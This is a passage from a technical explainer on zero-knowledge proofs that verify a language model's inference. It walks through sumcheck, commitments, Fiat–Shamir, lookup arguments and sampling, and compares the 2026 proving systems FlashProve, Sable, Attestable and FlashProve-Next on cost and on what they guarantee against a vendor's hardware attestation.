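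The proof must show that the prover knows the weights *W*, because proving only that suitable weights exist would mean little. A short commitment matches an astronomical number of possible sets of weights, even though nobody can find a second matching set. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) therefore requires a stronger property, knowledge soundness, under which a prover can succeed only if it holds the weights and the intermediate results.

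Zero knowledge hides the vendor's weights from the firm, but the vendor still has to read the firm's invoices to run the model, as Wang (2026) makes explicit in *NanoZK*.

### From a model to a proof

Systems differ in the details, but most follow these steps.

1. The vendor rewrites the model as integer arithmetic modulo a large prime *p*, so that numbers wrap round to 0 when they reach *p*. This is a finite field, in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division are all exact.
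2. It commits to the integer weights and publishes *c*. It does this once per model.
3. For each request, it runs the integer model and keeps the intermediate numbers, which cryptographers call the witness.
4. It proves that each layer's output follows from that layer's input and weights.
5. It links the layers, so that the output of one has to be the input of the next.
6. It replaces the verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function, which turns the whole exchange into a single file.

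Each position in a language model depends only on earlier positions, so the vendor can prove a single pass over the prompt and the finished reply instead of proving the reply one token at a time. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes this approach.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In one layer of Qwen2.5-32B, processing a 4,096-token prompt requires multiplying a 4,096 × 5,120 matrix of activations by a 5,120 × 27,648 matrix of weights, which takes about 580 billion multiplications. The sumcheck protocol, published in 1992, lets the firm check the result without repeating the multiplications.

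A small example shows how. Let A hold the activations, B the weights and C the product that the vendor claims:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The first step is to write each matrix as a polynomial that gives the matrix's entries when its variables are 0 or 1. With *r* for the row of A and C, *s* for the column of B and C, and *t* for the index that A and B share:

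A(r, t) = 1 + 2r + t

B(t, s) = 5 + 2t + s

C(r, s) = 19 + 24r + 3s + 4rs

The bottom-left entry of C, for instance, is C(1, 0) = 19 + 24 = 43. These polynomials are also defined at points that don't correspond to entries, and changing one entry of a matrix changes its polynomial at almost every point. The firm can therefore detect a single wrong entry by checking one random point.

Suppose it picks row point 2 and column point 3. From the claimed product, it calculates C(2, 3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100. If the product is right, the rule for multiplying matrices also holds at this point:

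C(2, 3) = A(2, 0) × B(0, 3) + A(2, 1) × B(1, 3)

The vendor now sends a polynomial for the terms of this sum, with *t* left open:

g(t) = A(2, t) × B(t, 3) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t)

The firm checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. This shows that *g* fits the claim, but not that *g* came from the real A and B. The firm picks another random number, say *t* = 4, and calculates g(4) = 9 × 16 = 144. The vendor must then supply A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, with proofs that these values belong to the matrices it committed to. Their product is also 144, so the firm accepts the claim.

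Suppose the vendor changes the 43 in C to 44. The polynomial for C becomes 19 + 25r + 3s + 3rs, and the claim at the firm's chosen point drops to 96. The values of the correct *g* at 0 and 1 still add up to 100, so it fails the check. The vendor could instead send a false polynomial whose values add up to 96, such as 6t² + 10t + 40, which is 40 at 0 and 56 at 1. But at *t* = 4 it gives 176, while the committed matrices give 144.

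That false polynomial agrees with the true one only at *t* = 0 and *t* = 2. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the vendor's chance of passing this step is at most 2 divided by the number of possible challenges. An earlier step could also miss the false C, because it matches the real one when the row point is 0 or the column point is 1. Such accidents would be common with small numbers like these, so Solberg draws each challenge from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

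Each round halves the number of terms left in the sum, so larger matrices need more rounds. The Qwen layer has 5,120 terms per entry and needs 13 rounds, since 2¹³ is the first power of two above 5,120. Each round uses a quadratic, so the chance that a false claim passes all 13 is at most 26 in 2¹²⁴.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), by a different Wang, uses a related method. It multiplies the entries of each matrix by powers of a random number and adds them up, so that one equation covers the whole product. This reduces the number of constraints for an *a* × *n* matrix times an *n* × *b* matrix from about *anb* to *an* + *nb*. For the Qwen layer, the number would fall from 580 billion to about 163 million.

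### What the openings reveal

The last step of the example needs a polynomial commitment, which the vendor can open at a chosen point without showing the rest. Sable builds one from a Merkle tree. It first encodes each column of weights with an error-correcting code that doubles the column's length and ensures that any two different columns, once encoded, differ in more than half of their positions. Checking 153 random positions would therefore reveal a vendor's attempt to use different weights.

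Even a correct opening can leak secret information. The value B(4, 3) = 16 gives one equation in the four secret entries of B, and four such equations at well-chosen points would reveal them all. Solberg warns that Sable, which is sound but not zero-knowledge, would leak a model's weights in this way. A client could recover every weight after about 19,000 proofs. If the invoice vendor used Sable for 2,000 invoices a month, with one proof each, it would reach that number in less than ten months. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

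A zero-knowledge system mixes random numbers into the committed polynomials so that the openings look random. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's architecture determines how many openings each commitment will need, so the prover can add enough randomness in advance. This randomness can run out. According to Solberg, the hiding commitment in Anthropic's FlashProve can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests.

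A missing proof can also leak information. Suppose the vendor can't produce a proof when a hidden activation leaves its permitted range. A client could send chosen prompts, note which ones get no proof, and slowly learn about the hidden values. Song argues that any refusal rate above zero breaks strict zero knowledge after enough queries if it depends on hidden values.

### Linking the layers

If the vendor proved every layer separately, it could run the first layer on the real invoice and start the second from numbers it chose itself. Each proof would still be valid.

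One way to prevent this is the GKR protocol, which many of the systems for large models use. It works backwards from the reply. In the example, checking the claim about C left one claim about A and one about B. B holds weights, so the firm checks the claim about B against *c*. A is the output of the previous layer, so the claim about A becomes the starting point for checking that layer. This repeats until the remaining claim is about the prompt, which the firm already knows.

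The alternative is to commit to the numbers that pass between layers. Sanjaya and colleagues use the same masked commitment at the end of one sub-proof and the start of the next. Since the vendor can't open it to two different sets of numbers, both sub-proofs must use the same ones. The vendor can then generate all the sub-proofs in parallel. NanoZK links its layers with a chain of hashes, and Wang shows that the chances of error add up. If each part of a 32-layer model has an error of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the total is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. NanoZK can also rank the layers so that an auditor with little time checks the most sensitive ones first. However, a vendor that learned which layers the auditor skips could cheat in those.

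Recursive systems reduce the combined size of many sub-proofs by proving that a verifier would have accepted them. Wang's 2025 system merges the sub-proofs in pairs, like the hashes in a Merkle tree, until one proof of constant size covers the entire model. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) also uses this kind of compression to hide the model's architecture. Earlier systems and zkComposer assume that the verifier knows the architecture. A vendor that considers the number and size of its model's layers a trade secret would need to hide it.

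### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the matrix example, the firm has to send a random number after each message from the vendor. A Sable proof needs about a million of these numbers, and an auditor who arrives a year later can't send them. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces each random number with a hash of everything the vendor has sent so far. The vendor can compute the hashes alone, and anyone can recompute them later.

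The vendor must commit to its polynomial before it learns the challenge. Suppose the vendor with the false 44 knew beforehand that the challenge would be 4. It would need a quadratic whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 96 and whose value at 4 is 144. The polynomial t² + 23t + 36 meets both conditions, since 36 + 60 = 96 and 16 + 92 + 36 = 144, so the firm would accept the false product. With Fiat–Shamir, the challenge comes from a hash of the polynomial, so the vendor can't know the challenge before choosing the polynomial.

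Cryptographers use the same trick to prove that a protocol is zero-knowledge. They describe a simulator, a program that doesn't have the weights but may choose the challenges before it writes the messages. If the simulator can produce exchanges that nobody can tell apart from real ones, the real ones can't contain information about the weights. A real vendor can't choose the challenges first, because it doesn't control the hash that generates them.

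But a vendor can keep slightly changing a message in private until the hash gives a challenge it likes. If each attempt succeeds with probability at most ε, then *Q* attempts succeed with probability at most *Qε*. Sable's ε is 2⁻¹⁰³, which accounts for a puzzle that makes each attempt take more computation. A vendor that computed 2⁶⁴ hashes would succeed with probability at most about one in 550 billion.

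Cryptographers call a zero-knowledge proof a zkSNARK when it is also short and quick to check. Anthropic says it has made progress on this type of proof.

### Softmax, normalisation and activation functions

Sumcheck handles sums and products, but a transformer, the usual design for a language model, also uses functions that are not simple polynomials. Softmax uses exponentials and a division to turn attention scores into shares that add up to one. Normalisation divides a row of numbers by their typical size, which is computed using a square root. Activation functions such as SiLU follow a smooth curve. Wang avoids polynomial approximations of them all because the errors accumulate.

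For roots and divisions, the vendor can supply the answer and prove that it is right by multiplying. Wang's 2025 paper treats normalisation this way. Take the activations 3, 5, 8 and 10. Their squares add up to 198, which is 4 × 49 with 2 left over, so the mean square is 49 in whole numbers. The system adds 1 to avoid dividing by zero. If the vendor says that the root is 7, the proof has to show that

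7² ≤ 49 + 1 < 8²

Numbers in a finite field have no natural order. Modulo 101, for example, −1 and 100 are the same number. To prove that one number is at least as large as another, the vendor therefore shows that their difference appears in a table of small non-negative integers. This technique, called a lookup argument, also works for exponentials and activation functions.

Here is a tiny table for the function 100 × e⁻ˣ, rounded to whole numbers. The last column combines each pair into one number.

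| Input | Output | Input + 10 × output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1000 |
| 1 | 37 | 371 |
| 2 | 14 | 142 |

Suppose a layer uses input 1 twice and input 0 once. In the LogUp method, which Sable uses, the vendor proves that

1/(Z − 371) + 1/(Z − 371) + 1/(Z − 1000) = 2/(Z − 371) + 1/(Z − 1000) + 0/(Z − 142)

The left side has one fraction for each lookup in the run. The right side has one fraction for each row of the table, and its numerator is the number of times the vendor says it used that row. The hash supplies a random value for *Z* only after the vendor has committed to the lookups and the counts. If the vendor had used the false output 40 for input 1, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 401), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal except at a few values of *Z*.

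The multiplier, here 10, must also be random. If the vendor knew the multiplier in advance, it could use the false pair (11, 36), which also combines to 371.

LogUp has a weakness in small fields. If the vendor repeats the same false lookup exactly *p* times, the fractions sum to *p*/(Z − a), which is zero modulo *p*, so the false lookups drop out of the equation. Sable's prime *p* is only about 2.1 billion, while a 16,384-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, about half of *p*.

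For softmax, Sable first subtracts each score from the highest score in its row. It looks up the exponential of each difference, adds up the results, looks up the reciprocal of the total, and multiplies each exponential by that reciprocal. If a vendor named the wrong score as the highest, at least one difference would be negative, and the table has no negative inputs. Softmax needs one exponential for each pair of a token and an earlier token, in every attention head of every layer, or about 22 billion for 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B.

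The tables and rounding rules affect the answer as much as the weights do. A vendor that could write its own softmax table could change the model without changing the weights. Solberg therefore requires a registry to publish a hash of these constants alongside *c*, and says the server must never be the source of either.

A single missing check can also make the proof system unsound. Before Sable looks up an inverse square root, it multiplies or divides the sum of squares by a power of two to bring it into the table's range. If the sum is 130,050, the correct step is to divide by 4. But 130,050 × 2¹⁴ is exactly *p* + 32,767, which equals 32,767 in the field and is also within range. Without an extra check on the size of the sum, the vendor could use this second value, get a badly wrong scale, and still produce a proof that verifies. Primes of around 256 bits leave much more room before numbers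 wrap round, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that multiplying two such large numbers takes several smaller multiplications on ordinary hardware.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the FlashProve team proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean to compare with the fast one for daily use, and the two agreed on every test. Anthropic still doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, so someone has to read the Lean statements by hand. The program that makes the proofs isn't formally checked. A bug there couldn't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights.

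### The proved model and the served model

Most services run their models in floating point, where the order of additions affects the result. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so a model converted to integers has exactly one right answer for the vendor to prove. The conversion, called quantisation, multiplies each number by a scale and rounds the result. With a scale of 128, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47, which stands for about 0.367.

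Sable uses 8-bit integers for weights and for the inputs to matrix products, and 24-bit integers for the activations carried from layer to layer. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. According to Solberg, the 8-bit numbers in the attention step cause about a third of the accuracy gap. FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

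These figures make the difference look larger than it would be on many tasks. In ordinary prose, several next words are often about equally likely, and a tiny change in the scores can reverse their order. Two Qwen3 models converted for Sable stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on the multiple-choice test MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Copying an account number from an invoice has few plausible alternatives, so the original and converted models would probably agree. But they could still differ in rare cases, and the auditor may have tested only the 16-bit model.

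The simplest solution is for the auditor to test the integer model and the vendor to serve that same model. The commitment in the audit report would then identify the exact model that handles the invoices, and the firm would accept any loss of accuracy from the conversion. If the vendor instead serves the floating-point model and proves the integer one, the two will sometimes choose different tokens, and even an honest vendor won't be able to prove the replies where they differ.

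Song tries to avoid the conversion with FlashProve-Next, in which the vendor runs its usual floating-point model and records the numbers it produces. The proof then checks random pieces of the calculation, allowing each one a rounding error that the vendor has committed to in advance. Each check starts from the recorded numbers, so small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

The system's weakness is that its random checks, by default, guarantee detection only when at least half of the calculation (measured in compute) or half of the generated tokens break the rules. If exactly half of the pieces are bad, *k* checks miss them all with probability (1/2)ᵏ. To limit the risk to 2⁻⁴⁰ even if the vendor makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, *k* must be at least 104. Song uses 105 checks in each of three groups, 315 in total. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth takes 2,073 checks, and the proof then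 needs about 6.6 times the resources.

Song argues that the default is strict enough to catch the ways vendors actually save money, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, which makes nearly every piece wrong. That is a fair argument about cost-cutting, but it doesn't help against a vendor that wants to steal by changing the account number, which is a small part of a payment instruction. Song says the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output, so the invoice firm would need a proof that covers every token.

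### Sampled replies

The equation Model(W, x) = y assumes that each prompt has one correct reply. This is true if the model always picks the token with the highest score. The vendor can then prove each choice by showing that the chosen token's score is at least as high as every other, which takes 152,064 comparisons per token for Qwen2.5-32B. But most services choose tokens partly at random, so a proof has to cover the random numbers too.

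Sable adds them to the claim. The firm sends a nonce with its prompt. A hash of the nonce, the weight commitment, the prompt and the settings gives a seed, which determines the random number for each token. Suppose three candidate tokens have weights of 60, 30 and 10. The first covers the numbers 0 to 59, the second 60 to 89, and the third 90 to 99. If the seed gives 72, the model has to choose the second token. The proof covers the exponentials behind these token weights and the comparisons, using lookups for both, so the vendor can't pick another token and attribute the choice to chance.

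The source of the seed matters here for the same reason as when a verifier reruns the model. In Sable, the vendor can't choose the seed, but it could refuse requests until the firm sends a nonce that produces a reply the vendor likes. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt. FlashProve-Next also covers sampling, using a secret key that the vendor commits to in advance, but the vendor contributes its own nonce. Song doesn't try to prevent the vendor from testing many nonces and keeping the best reply.

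FlashProve doesn't check sampling. According to Solberg, each proof under the default policy covers a single token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply, but its test is looser than requiring each token to be the top choice.

The claim also has to specify where a reply ends. Suppose the model writes "Pay $4,200 once the supplier confirms the new account" and the vendor delivers only "Pay $4,200". The model chose every token in the short version. Sable requires the last token to be a stop marker unless the reply has reached its maximum length, and it allows no stop marker earlier, so the short version would fail. In FlashProve, it would pass as a shorter reply.

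The prompt raises a similar problem. As Xia and colleagues put it, a proof certifies only the relation that its designers encoded. If *x* is the firm's invoice but the vendor secretly adds instructions before it, the model's real input is not *x*. Sable deals with this by requiring the client to see the entire input, including any system prompt, which a vendor may not want to show. FlashProve-Next keeps the system prompt secret but makes the vendor commit to it along with the weights. The firm can then be sure that the prompt hasn't changed since an auditor read it.

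## What proofs of large models cost in 2026

Early proof systems for machine learning handled small image classifiers. In 2024, zkLLM extended this to language models with 13 billion parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one pass over a 2,048-token prompt took zkLLM 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

Much of the cost comes from the record of the calculation. For one 16,384-token text on Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg counts about 600 billion numbers that the prover has to commit to. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes, about 75 times the size of the model's weights in 8-bit form. Sable never holds the whole record at once. It goes through the model layer by layer, twice, and recomputes numbers instead of storing them. Xia and colleagues point to a second cause. GPUs get their speed on AI work from special circuits for low-precision matrix multiplication,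 but provers need exact arithmetic in a finite field and until very recently did not use those circuits.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published FlashProve on November 2, 2026, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec reports these figures:

- **Proving:** about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, with 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of main memory.
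- **Proof size:** 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request, the longest that FlashProve accepts.
- **Checking:** about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one.
- **Committing to the weights:** about 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests. Each client downloads 6.5 MB for this.

Maverick is affordable to prove partly because each token uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters, or about 4%. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its layers contain a large set of smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the prover's work grows with the number of parameters each token uses.

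FlashProve also saves work by waiting until the replies are finished. It can then process all the tokens of a reply together, and combine requests from different customers in one batch. Razzaq gives speeds of 17.41 tokens per second for a single request and 111.23 for a batch of 24. If every request has 1,024 tokens, the single request takes 59 seconds and the batch takes 221. These two results fit a simple formula:

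proving time ≈ 52 seconds + 7 seconds × number of requests

The formula gives 500 seconds for a batch of 64. The measured speed of 123.31 tokens per second corresponds to 531 seconds, although batches that large were unreliable on an 80 GB card.

The prover probably spends most of the fixed 52 seconds on the weights. Even at 4 bits each, 400 billion weights take up 200 GB, which is too much for the GPU, so the prover streams them in from main memory. It also has to prove that they match the commitment. Xia and colleagues measured fine-tuning proofs and found that the time for this second step hardly changed as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens. At a batch size of 24, each item's share of the fixed time is already small enough that larger batches gain little.

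Batching also lets one commitment cover more requests. FlashProve's limit of 688,127 batches per commitment allows the reported 16 million requests only if each batch holds about 24. A vendor that proved each request separately would have to publish a new commitment after 688,127 requests, and the auditor would presumably have to confirm that the new commitment was to the same weights.

### What 110 tokens per second means

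The figure of 110 tokens per second includes every token the prover processes, even those in the prompt. The default policy checks only one token per proof, so a batch of 24 full-length requests gives 24 checked tokens in 221 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

Suppose the invoice agent's payment instruction is 40 tokens long. Proving each token separately under the default policy would take about six minutes of GPU time at the full request length and produce 750 MB of proofs. The optional policy can cover all 40 tokens in one proof, but its test is looser.

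Pogorelec reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model in vLLM, a common serving program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Song describes the baseline as prefill, the stage in which a model reads a text all at once. This fits the numbers, because a proving rate of 111 tokens per second per GPU implies a baseline of about 8,000 (72 × 111), much faster than a model this large normally writes. Writing a token takes more GPU time than reading one, so the overhead on a request with a long reply should be lower than 72 times if a single proof covers the whole reply. It would be far higher if each token had a separate proof.

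For the invoice firm, the 1,024-token limit is probably a bigger problem than the overhead. The system prompt, the list of tools, the invoice and the payment instruction would all have to fit in roughly 750 English words. The firm would also have to use the integer version of the model. Solberg notes that the FlashProve team ran no task benchmarks on this version, so there is little evidence of how well it would read an invoice. Constantin describes the release as "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

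### Sable

Sable, which Solberg published the same month, proves a whole reply bit for bit, including the sampling. Solberg tested it on Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, with texts of up to 16,384 tokens. The tests ran on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, and needed at most 188 GB of main memory.

In exchange, Sable gives up zero knowledge and produces much larger proofs, from 111 to 500 MB. Checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single CPU core.

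The table below compares the systems in common units. The FlashProve speeds come from Razzaq, the Sable results from Solberg, and the results for zkLLM and the start-up Attestable from Xia and colleagues. "Active parameters" are those the model uses for each token.

| System and test | Active parameters | GPU | Seconds per 1,000 tokens | Seconds per 1,000 tokens, per billion active parameters | Proof size |
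|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | A100 | 392 | 30 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B, one request | 31 billion | H100 | 19 | 0.61 | 4.6–8.3 MB |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick, one request | 16 billion | H100 | 57 | 3.6 | 18.8 MB |
| FlashProve, 24 requests at once | 16 billion | H100 | 9.0 | 0.56 | 18.8 MB per request |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 23 | 0.70 | 141 MB |
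| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, four texts of 4,096 tokens | 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 15 | 0.48 | 111–500 MB |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, one text of 16,384 tokens | 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 24 | 0.75 | 111–500 MB |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B, 4,096 tokens | 32.8 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 30 | 0.91 | 111–500 MB |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens | 3.3 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 21 | 6.3 | 111–500 MB |

Xia and colleagues warn that results like these aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in security level, number format, input length and hardware. A difference of 20% or 30% between two rows therefore means little. The gap between zkLLM and the 2026 systems is too large to dismiss, even though newer GPUs account for some of it. According to Solberg, zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per active parameter and token.

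The last row shows that using a mixture-of-experts model doesn't always make proofs fast. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen3-32B, yet Sable took 70% as long to prove it. FlashProve benefits much more from inactive experts. By Solberg's comparison, it is 6 to 11 times faster per active parameter than Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it also hides the weights.

The overheads reported for Sable and FlashProve don't show which prover needs less compute, because they use different baselines and a slower baseline gives a smaller ratio. Sable's overhead is lower, at 41 to 50 times the time needed to compute the same tokens, but Solberg measured it against Sable's own integer engine, while the FlashProve team used vLLM on eight H100s.

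Proof size depends heavily on the type of commitment. zkLLM's proofs are tiny because it uses elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. FlashProve and Sable use hash functions, which should withstand such a computer but make the proofs much larger. Quantum resistance could matter to an auditor who expects to rely on a proof many years from now.

Solberg plans to shrink Sable's proofs with recursion and to add zero knowledge in the outer layers. Most of the verifier's work is hashing. Solberg has cut the hashing for a 4,096-token proof from 17.8 million steps to 4.2 million, and has built a circuit that proves each step in 2.8 microseconds. At that rate, the core proof of the hashing would take about 12 seconds, compared with 92.5 seconds for the original proof, but the rest of the recursive system doesn't exist yet.

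### Attestable and FlashProve-Next

Attestable launched on August 11, 2026, with $20 million in funding. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company said that others had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. Attestable's speed on a single request is 53 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B. FlashProve reached about 17 on a single request with a model that has half as many active parameters, so Attestable would be about six times faster after adjusting for active parameters. Its proofs are also less than half the size of FlashProve's.

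Attestable allows about 16,000 tokens, enough for many invoices and the agent's instructions. According to noze, the company says that this limit and its use of integer matrix multiplication are temporary, and it calls its benchmarks alpha results. If the benchmarks hold up in a finished product, Attestable would be closer than FlashProve to what the invoice firm needs. The firm would still need to find out whether each proof covers every token of the reply and how it handles sampling.

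FlashProve-Next, the system that spot-checks a model's ordinary floating-point calculation, is at an earlier stage. Song reports an 8.4 MB proof for the small, 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B, which took 450 seconds of GPU time. That run used 153 checks and needed an outside party to supply the random seed. A cheating vendor would have about a one-in-a-million chance of success, a much weaker guarantee than the 315-check version gives, which anyone can verify. Song hasn't yet proved that this faster version of the prover is zero-knowledge.

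The number of checks doesn't grow with the model, so the cost should rise more slowly than model size, though it is too early to tell by how much. Song ran the prover on Qwen3-4B with only a handful of checks, and ran only one component of the prover on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the weights public. The evidence that the tolerances don't reject honest vendors' work is stronger. Across five models, they wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication.

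The tolerances also let a vendor save money by skipping some of the computation. When a model reads a long text, it gives most earlier tokens very little attention, and skipping those tokens changes the result by no more than rounding does. Song estimates that on Qwen3-4B a vendor could skip up to 12–15% of the computation at about 4,000 tokens, and up to 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more intermediate value for each attention step lowers these limits to 6–8% and 19–37%. The replies would hardly change, so a firm might not mind, but it would be paying for work the vendor hadn't done.

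### What the invoice firm would pay

Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, using public GPU prices. With one model call per invoice, proofs for 2,000 invoices a month would cost $128 and take about 51 hours on one GPU. Five calls per invoice would raise the cost to $640. FlashProve would be cheaper if every request fitted into 1,024 tokens and one proof per request were enough. Proving 2,000 requests in batches of 24 would take about five hours on an H100, or $20 a month at an assumed $4 an hour.

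These costs are small compared with a disputed payment of $4,200. The delay is also acceptable, because an invoice can usually wait a few minutes, though a person chatting with the model couldn't. Storage is more of a nuisance. One Sable proof per invoice would take up about 3.4 TB a year, compared with 450 GB for FlashProve.

A large model company that kept 1,000 GPUs busy reading prompts would need another 72,000 to 94,000 GPUs to prove all of that work with FlashProve. It could instead charge extra for proofs of important requests, or prove only a sample of its calls.

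Long conversations would also be expensive. In attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text makes this part of the work about four times as large. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds for one text with the same total length. Solberg says that attention accounts for about half of the work at 16,384 tokens. If the same pattern continued to 131,072 tokens, eight times as long, the attention part would take 64 times as long and the rest eight times:

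199 × 64 + 199 × 8 ≈ 14,300 seconds, or about four hours

At Solberg's GPU price, that proof would cost about $10. An agent that keeps a long history and calls the model dozens of times could easily reach such lengths.

### How ready the technology is

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still rated zkML as "Requires R&D", meaning that key components are missing and the technology is roughly 5 to 10 years away. Ansari sorts 20 ways to govern AI models in use into four levels of readiness. The next level up, "near-term", covers technology that exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up. Where sources disagree, Ansari takes the more cautious view.

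For some uses, the November results suggest that rating is too pessimistic. An auditor can already use Sable, whose code is public, to check short replies from an open-weight model. FlashProve has shown that one GPU can produce a proof for a 400-billion-parameter model while keeping its weights hidden. Both seem to fit Ansari's description of near-term technology, and better hardware could make proving faster. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 hardware accelerators for zero-knowledge proofs and found that only three had results on machine-learning models, all of them image networks.

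The older rating still seems right for an agent that runs on a closed model. Its vendor would need one system that checks sampling, handles longer texts and hides the weights. Sable does the first two but can leak the weights, while FlashProve hides the weights but accepts only short texts and doesn't check sampling. The vendor would also have to serve an integer version of its model, and the published accuracy tests cover only open models of up to 400 billion parameters.

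## What a proof adds to attestation, and what it does not

Attestation slows a model by a few percent on many workloads, while FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model. The extra computation is worthwhile for the invoice firm only if a proof gives it something a hardware report can't. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) weighs the same choice for American bank supervisors, who want to check a bank's models without taking copies of the weights or the customers' records. It finds TEEs faster and simpler to deploy. Proofs remove the need to trust a hardware maker, and the paper regards the choice as a policy decision. For the invoice firm, the choice depends mostly on who can physically open the server.

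### Evidence that doesn't depend on the server

A vendor with an interposer can get false reports signed with a genuine chip's key. The interposer doesn't help the vendor make a false proof, because soundness holds even if the prover is dishonest and controls all of its hardware and software. If an intruder took over the server, as happened at NEAR AI, the firm would still reject any reply that the committed model hadn't produced. But the intruder could copy every invoice while all the proofs remained valid.

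A proof is also easier to rely on years later. An auditor can check it with the commitment, the prompt, the reply and a copy of the verifier program. To check an old hardware report, the auditor also needs the chip maker's certificates and has to consider whether someone has since stolen a signing key. A thief who extracts a key in 2028 could sign a report about a run that supposedly took place in 2026, and the forgery could pass as real unless a public log had recorded the real reports at the time. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a secret signing key, so a thief can't forge one this way.

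The proof doesn't show when the vendor ran the model, or that the vendor sent the reply to anyone. Next year the vendor could run the audited model on this year's invoice and prove the result. The firm should therefore keep a signed copy of each reply it receives, and use the proof to check that the audited model could have produced that reply.

### What attestation covers and a proof leaves out

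The vendor has to read an invoice to run the model and make the proof, so the proof gives the firm no privacy from the vendor. Cryptographic methods such as homomorphic encryption let a computer process data it can't read, but Xia and colleagues note that this work addresses confidentiality, not verifiability. A TEE can keep the invoice from the vendor's staff. It can also protect the weights from thieves, which Anthropic gives as one of its two main reasons for working on confidential inference. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights only from the people who check the proof.

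A TEE can also run almost any program. The vendor could put the email reader, the purchase-order lookup and the payment limits inside it with little rewriting, and the measurement would cover them all. A proof covers only calculations that someone has turned into equations. Systems called zkVMs can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly, so the vendor could in principle prove its payment-limit check too. But no proof of this kind can show that an email came from the supplier or that the bank carried out a payment, because those events happen outside the calculation. An attested program can at least record what it received over the network.

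Finally, a hardware report identifies a chip, but a proof looks the same whichever chips the vendor used to make it. This matters little to the invoice firm but a great deal to a regulator. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with AI pacing requirements, which are rules on how fast companies may develop AI. Razzaq describes the idea as letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. A proof can show that the calculation took place, but a regulator would need other evidence to know which chips performed it and what the remaining chips were doing.

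### What can still go wrong

A proof needs sound cryptography, a correct verifier program and a commitment from a trustworthy source. The table compares how proofs and attestations fail.

| Failure | Effect on a hardware report | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Someone extracts a signing key from a chip | The thief can forge reports | None |
| An intruder enters the server after start-up | The report still looks correct | The intruder can't prove a false reply, but can read the invoices |
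| Someone breaks the hash function | Measurements no longer identify the software | Proofs built on that hash function are no longer reliable |
| The program that checks the evidence has a bug | The firm may accept a bad report | The firm may accept a false proof |
| The vendor supplies the expected hash or commitment | The firm doesn't know which model it identifies | The same |

Outsiders have studied FlashProve's kind of cryptography for some time. According to Razzaq, it belongs to the same family as the proofs behind Starknet, a blockchain network where a thief could profit from a false proof. The firm can benefit from this scrutiny only if the vendor discloses which proof system it uses. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* pointed out that Attestable had not declared its proof system as of August 12, so nobody outside the company could review its soundness.

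### Where the commitment comes from

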